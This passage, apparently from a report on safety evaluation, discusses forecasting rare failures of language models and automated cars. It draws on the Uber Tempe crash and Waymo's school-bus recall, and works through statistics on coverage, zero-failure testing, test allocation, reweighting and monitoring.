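Small errors in the estimated trend grow the further it is extrapolated. If the largest probability in the example rose fivefold instead of tenfold with each tenfold increase in queries, the forecast for a million queries would be 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 100. The tenfold pattern also cannot continue to a billion queries, because the forecast probability would exceed 1, and the test data may not show where the pattern stops holding.

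*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a formula for the probability that at least one of n independent queries exceeds a chosen risk limit. The probability is 1 − Fⁿ, where F is the share of queries within the limit, and the reasoning is the same as for an unseen scenario category. If 99.99% of queries are within the limit, the probability is about 10% for 1,000 queries and 63% for 10,000. F is hard to estimate when the test contains few or no queries above the limit, so the paper uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the height of rare floods.

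Its experiment used 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, for a total of 7,725. The researchers used 30% to make the forecast and treated the other 70% as deployment. The deployment set was only about 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, a much shorter extrapolation than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. If the split was random, nearly every original query had paraphrases in both sets, so the experiment mainly tested new wordings of requests already in the evaluation set.

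Both methods need test queries that resemble those the model receives in use, and AILuminate's balanced prompts do not resemble them. A forecast can also go out of date even if the model stays the same. If a company tests a chatbot on ordinary conversations and later connects it to customers' email accounts, both the queries and the possible harms change. Testers must also name a behaviour before they can measure its probability. If nobody had thought of an agent losing a safety instruction in a summary, testers could not forecast it even from a sample of a million queries.

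## Road incidents and the gap between coverage and operational risk

The best check on a safety claim is what happens in use. Some of that evidence is public for automated cars, because US investigators can obtain and publish a car's records after a serious incident. They did so after a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and they are now investigating driverless taxis that passed stopped school buses. The Tempe car's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The taxis met school buses thousands of times a week, according to their operator, and sometimes passed them while children were getting on or off.

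### A pedestrian outside the crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit a 49-year-old woman at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, killing her. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the probable cause as the Uber employee at the wheel looking at her phone instead of the road. It lists Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

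The car's sensors picked up the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
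| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The NTSB gave three reasons why the software never predicted her path correctly. It did not classify her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk, because the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could still have predicted a crossing from her speed if it had classified her as a pedestrian for long enough.

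The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but did not brake for one second, a delay Uber had built in in case of false alarms. It then began to slow the vehicle only gradually, because it was not designed to brake hard when doing so could only make a collision less severe.

Uber's staff knew that people crossed in such places. The test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators reported occasionally meeting pedestrians in the middle of a block, which their training had prepared them for. The scenario was also within the car's ODD, since Uber allowed tests on urban roads at night and at up to 45 mph. A list of weather, lighting and road types could have covered all of that evening's conditions without including a pedestrian crossing mid-block.

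NTSB's findings concern the software's design and Uber's safety management, so they don't show which images Uber had collected. More images of people pushing bicycles might have helped the software recognise the pedestrian, but they could not have made it keep her earlier positions. Uber later changed both the tracking and the possible goals. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake more than four seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, and because the new version also contained other changes, we cannot tell how much each one contributed.

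### Stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta

In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that displays its stop signals. Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly failed to do this after a software update in 2025. The company explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety.

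Waymo's software is designed to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The August 2025 release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Afterwards, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road. The feature had existed before the release without causing this problem.

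| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software, which reaches most of its cars in mid-September |
| 22 September 2025 | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph and passes a bus |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs a correction in all 3,067 affected cars |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files the recall |
| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo car passes a bus in Austin |
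| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces an inquiry into whether the correction worked |

Sources differ on the number of violations. Waymo's filing lists 12 police citations related to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the regulator to Waymo, refers to a letter in which the Austin school district documented 19 incidents. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that the district's total had reached 23 by late January 2026, and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine incidents since May 2025. If any of the Atlanta incidents happened before the August release, they must have had another cause.

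The correction makes the car prioritize staying still over getting out of the way. Violations continued, and in January 2026 CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four in Austin since the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that by November NHTSA had opened its inquiry into 2,895 cars and said that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo finished installing the correction. If both reports are correct, NHTSA must have counted many incidents that happened after the CBS report or outside Austin. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

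NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the case of 12 January, which happened in daylight and clear weather on a dry road. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but the sequence shows that a failure can depend on a person who would never appear in a dataset of road scenes.

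These accounts contain only one brief public statement about data. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, report that Waymo met the school district in December to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that Waymo thought more data might help, but it doesn't show what Waymo's earlier data contained. A count of scenarios probably wouldn't have revealed the August fault beforehand, because "stopped school bus, clear day" is covered as soon as a dataset has enough examples, whatever the car does after it stops.

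### Five per cent of encounters and 68% of failures

An invented calculation shows how little coverage can reveal about failures. Take the pedestrian detector from the start, whose image collection has no crossings on rainy nights, and assume these frequencies and failure rates:

| Scenario | Share of crossings | Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 crossings | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
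| Day, dry | 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 10% |
| Day, rain | 15% | 0.4% | 60 | 8% |
| Night, dry | 10% | 1% | 100 | 14% |
| Night, rain (no images) | 5% | 10% | 500 | 68% |
| All | 100% | 0.73% | 730 | 100% |

The collection covers three of the four scenarios, or 75%, and those three account for 95% of crossings. But more than two thirds of the failures happen in the remaining 5%. Making the detector perfect on dry days, when most crossings happen, would prevent 70 failures, while halving its failure rate on rainy nights would prevent 250.

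The team cannot measure the 10% failure rate on rainy nights because it has no rainy-night images to test on. If that rate were 1%, rainy nights would account for 18% of failures, and if it were 30%, they would account for 87%. If the team tested only the scenarios it had, in their normal proportions, it would find 230 failures in 95,000 crossings and report a failure rate of 0.24%, a third of the actual overall rate.

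Knowing how often the untested scenario occurs at least gives a worst case. If the detector failed at every crossing on rainy nights, the total would be 5,230 failures per 100,000 crossings, or 5.2%. A team that has to show a failure rate below 1% therefore cannot do so from test results alone while 5% of crossings remain untested, however well the detector does on the rest. The missing mass is useful for the same reason, since it gives an upper bound on how much unseen scenarios could add to the failure rate.

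The table treats all failures as equally bad, but operational risk also depends on severity. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, and she had minor injuries. In a statement quoted by Blad, Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's own model. If that figure is right, the human driver's car would have had more than five times the kinetic energy, since energy grows with the square of speed. A count of collisions would give both outcomes the same weight.

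### Tests without a failure

A team that fills the gap with one rainy-night image and sees the detector succeed has learned almost nothing. The coupon formula for a single unseen category also works for failures. After n independent tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The approximation is poor for small n, so the table gives exact values:

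| Independent tests, all passed | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one image is enough for a scenario to count as covered, a detector can pass every test in a set with 100% coverage, although its failure rate in any particular scenario might be as high as 95%.

The same arithmetic means that large failure rates take few tests to find. A detector that fails on 10% of rainy nights has a 90% chance of passing one rainy-night test but less than a 5% chance of passing 29 independent ones. Those 29 tests would very probably expose the problem in the example, whereas a random sample would need about 580 crossings to include that many rainy nights.

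Deaths are much rarer, so demonstrating a low death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles. Roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven on US roads. The operator of an automated fleet would need 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the fleet does no worse. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 470 million. Showing that the fleet is twice as safe as human drivers would take 600 million miles without a death.

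Waymo's fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, according to the document that opened NHTSA's investigation. At that pace, 300 million miles would take almost three years, but the software changes much faster than that. The release with the school-bus fault was in wide use for about eight weeks, or about 16 million miles. Driving that far without a death would only have shown that the rate was below about 19 deaths per 100 million miles.

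Miles driven with older software provide some evidence about the safety of a new release, because most of the software stays the same. The school-bus fault shows that relying on them is risky. The feature that made the cars drive on was already present during earlier driving, but it became dangerous only when engineers changed a different part of the software.

The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful for a fleet of cars with identical software. Lung and Carlson report that when the power failed across much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic because the traffic lights were out.

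Uber's 50,000 trips on the Tempe route are a smaller example. Even if the trips had been independent, had all used the same software and had involved no deaths, they would have shown only that fewer than about one trip in 17,000 ends in a death. At that rate, another 50,000 trips would cause about three deaths on average.

### More samples where the risk is higher

One remedy is to require more samples of the scenarios that contribute most to the risk. Salay and Czarnecki warned that a representative dataset tends to contain few safety-critical cases. ISO 26262, as they describe it, rates hazards from ASIL A, the lowest risk, to ASIL D, the highest, and calls for more rigorous development as the rating rises. A team could set its sample requirements in the same way, for example 100 images of a low-risk scenario and 1,000 of a high-risk one.

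For testing, we can calculate how much this helps. Suppose the team can afford 2,000 tests of the detector and wants to estimate its overall failure rate, which is really 0.73%. If it tests each scenario separately and weights the results by frequency, survey statistics gives the best allocation:

tests in s ∝ pₛ × √(fₛ(1 − fₛ))

Here pₛ is the scenario's frequency in operation and fₛ its failure rate. The last column below is the standard error, in percentage points.

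| Allocation of 2,000 tests | Dry day / rainy day / dry night / rainy night | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to operation | 1,400 / 300 / 200 / 100 | 0.18 |
| Equal | 500 / 500 / 500 / 500 | 0.13 |
| Best for the overall rate | 783 / 335 / 352 / 530 | 0.13 |

The best allocation gives rainy nights 27% of the tests, although they make up only 5% of crossings. Giving each scenario the same number of tests works almost as well and doesn't require knowing the failure rates, which a team seldom knows in advance. The proportional test set would need nearly twice as many tests to do as well. If some failures are more harmful than others, the team can multiply each scenario's share by its severity.

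For training, the benefit is harder to predict. Extra images of rainy nights may lower the failure rate in those conditions, but only an experiment can show by how much. They also help only if the fault is in something that training on them can change. In Tempe, two of NTSB's three reasons concerned how the software handled objects after detecting them. Waymo corrected the school-bus fault by changing the software's priorities, and its filing does not mention new training data. More tests with stopped buses, unlike more photographs of buses, might have exposed that fault before release, but only if the tests continued until the software determined that the car was blocking the road.

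### Reweighting test results

Once a test set contains more rainy nights than the road does, its raw failure rate is misleading. In the equal allocation, the detector would fail about 58 of 2,000 tests, or 2.9%, four times the real rate. O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, correct for this by weighting each scenario's result by its frequency in operation:

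predicted failure rate = Σₛ pₛ × (failures in s / tests in s)

This brings the 2.9% back to 0.73%. The team can also reuse the tests for a different place. The paper's example is a perception system tested in Palo Alto that will operate in Seattle. Weather records can supply the new frequencies, so the team needs no new images. If a rainier city had 50% of its crossings on dry days, 20% on rainy days, 15% on dry nights and 15% on rainy nights, the same detector's predicted failure rate would be 1.8%, more than twice the earlier 0.73%.

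O'Brien and colleagues tried the method on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal up to 50 inches away without hitting a moving obstacle. They counted a collision as a harmful failure and never reaching the goal as a harmless one. In 100,000 tests spread evenly over the obstacle's speed, its starting time and the distance to the goal, the robot succeeded in 90.35%, failed harmlessly in 4.18% and collided in 5.47%.

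All the collisions occurred when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away. If every goal in operation were between 30 and 50 inches away, and nothing else changed, reweighting would raise the predicted collision rate from 5.47% to about 13.7%. If every goal were within 30 inches, the predicted rate would be zero. The paper reports accurate predictions for operating conditions very different from those of the tests. The researchers also used the failures they found to design a safety function, which in one example cut harmful failures by a factor of 700 while the robot still usually succeeded.

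The experiment suited the method well. Three numbers described each scenario completely, apart from some sensor noise, and the researchers divided the range of possible scenarios into 1,000 boxes with about 100 tests in each. Camera images are harder to handle because a detector may succeed on some pictures of a scenario and fail on others. O'Brien and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

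Reweighting also requires test results for every scenario. Without any rainy-night tests, there is no failure rate to multiply by 5%. With only one such test, and accurate rates for the other scenarios, the predicted overall failure rate would be 0.23% if the detector passed and 5.23% if it failed, both far from the true rate.

Errors in the frequencies matter too. If rainy nights made up 8% of crossings instead of 5%, with correspondingly fewer dry days, the failure rate would be 1.03% rather than 0.73%. Burton (2022) argues in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that nobody can fully characterise this distribution for a system as complex as an automated car, so any measured failure rate is only an approximation.

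Burton's criterion for acceptable safety divides the probability of situations that the system handles correctly by the probability of all situations that satisfy the designers' assumptions. Both probabilities exclude situations that violate the assumptions. If designers assumed that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, the criterion would ignore the Tempe crossing, and the system could score 100%. Burton therefore requires a separate argument that the assumptions are valid and stay valid in operation.

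### Monitoring and crash rates

Monitoring after release does not depend on a list of scenarios, because the cars encounter whatever scenarios occur in traffic, as often as they really occur. Waymo found the first school-bus case this way in October 2025, when its engineers noticed that cars were passing stopped buses more often than before and traced the behaviour to its cause. The first cars received the correction 44 days after the first case, and all of them had it after 56 days. That is fast by the standards of car recalls, but children were getting on and off buses near the faulty cars throughout those weeks.

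Monitoring can also test whether a correction works, if someone counts the encounters as well as the violations. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. Suppose the number is 2,000 and the cars had no violations in 20 weeks of school. The 3/n rule would then give an upper bound of about one violation in 13,000 encounters. Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March is weaker evidence, because police do not cite every violation, and the first known case did not lead to a citation.

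Crash rates summarise operational experience by comparing crashes per mile for the automated fleet with crashes per mile for human drivers on similar roads. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports a Waymo spokesperson's claim, made in December 2025, that the company's cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. The claim comes from the company whose cars are in question, but if the comparison is fair, it is much better evidence about harm than any coverage figure. It reflects how the whole system performs in real traffic, including in scenarios that nobody thought to list.

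An average of this kind can hide a scenario in which the cars do worse than people. In an invented example, human drivers injure 1,200 pedestrians over some distance, 12 of them near stopped school buses, and an automated fleet injures 100 over the same distance, 24 of them near stopped school buses. The fleet injures one-twelfth as many pedestrians overall but twice as many near school buses. Waymo reports no collisions in any of the actual school-bus cases, but a crash rate could not have revealed the fault there either, because cars can illegally pass two dozen buses without hitting anyone.

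Uber's record before Tempe was uninformative in the same way. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents in which the test cars were driving themselves, none of which involved an Uber car hitting a pedestrian. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, in two the Uber car hit a bollard or a parked car, and in the other two a passing pedestrian damaged a stationary Uber car.

A fleet-wide violation rate can hide a local problem too. If Waymo's fleet met 2,000 school buses a week over 20 weeks, two dozen violations would be about one per 1,700 encounters. But all of those violations were in Austin, so if a tenth of the encounters took place there, the city's rate would be about one per 170. Austin's count comes from cameras mounted on its buses, so other cities may also have had violations that nobody recorded.

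Waymo maintains that it is safer around school buses than human drivers. According to a Waymo statement quoted by CBS News, human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year. But human drivers also pass far more buses than Waymo's cars do, so the totals cannot show which group is safer. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by its encounters with stopped buses, in the same city and over the same months.
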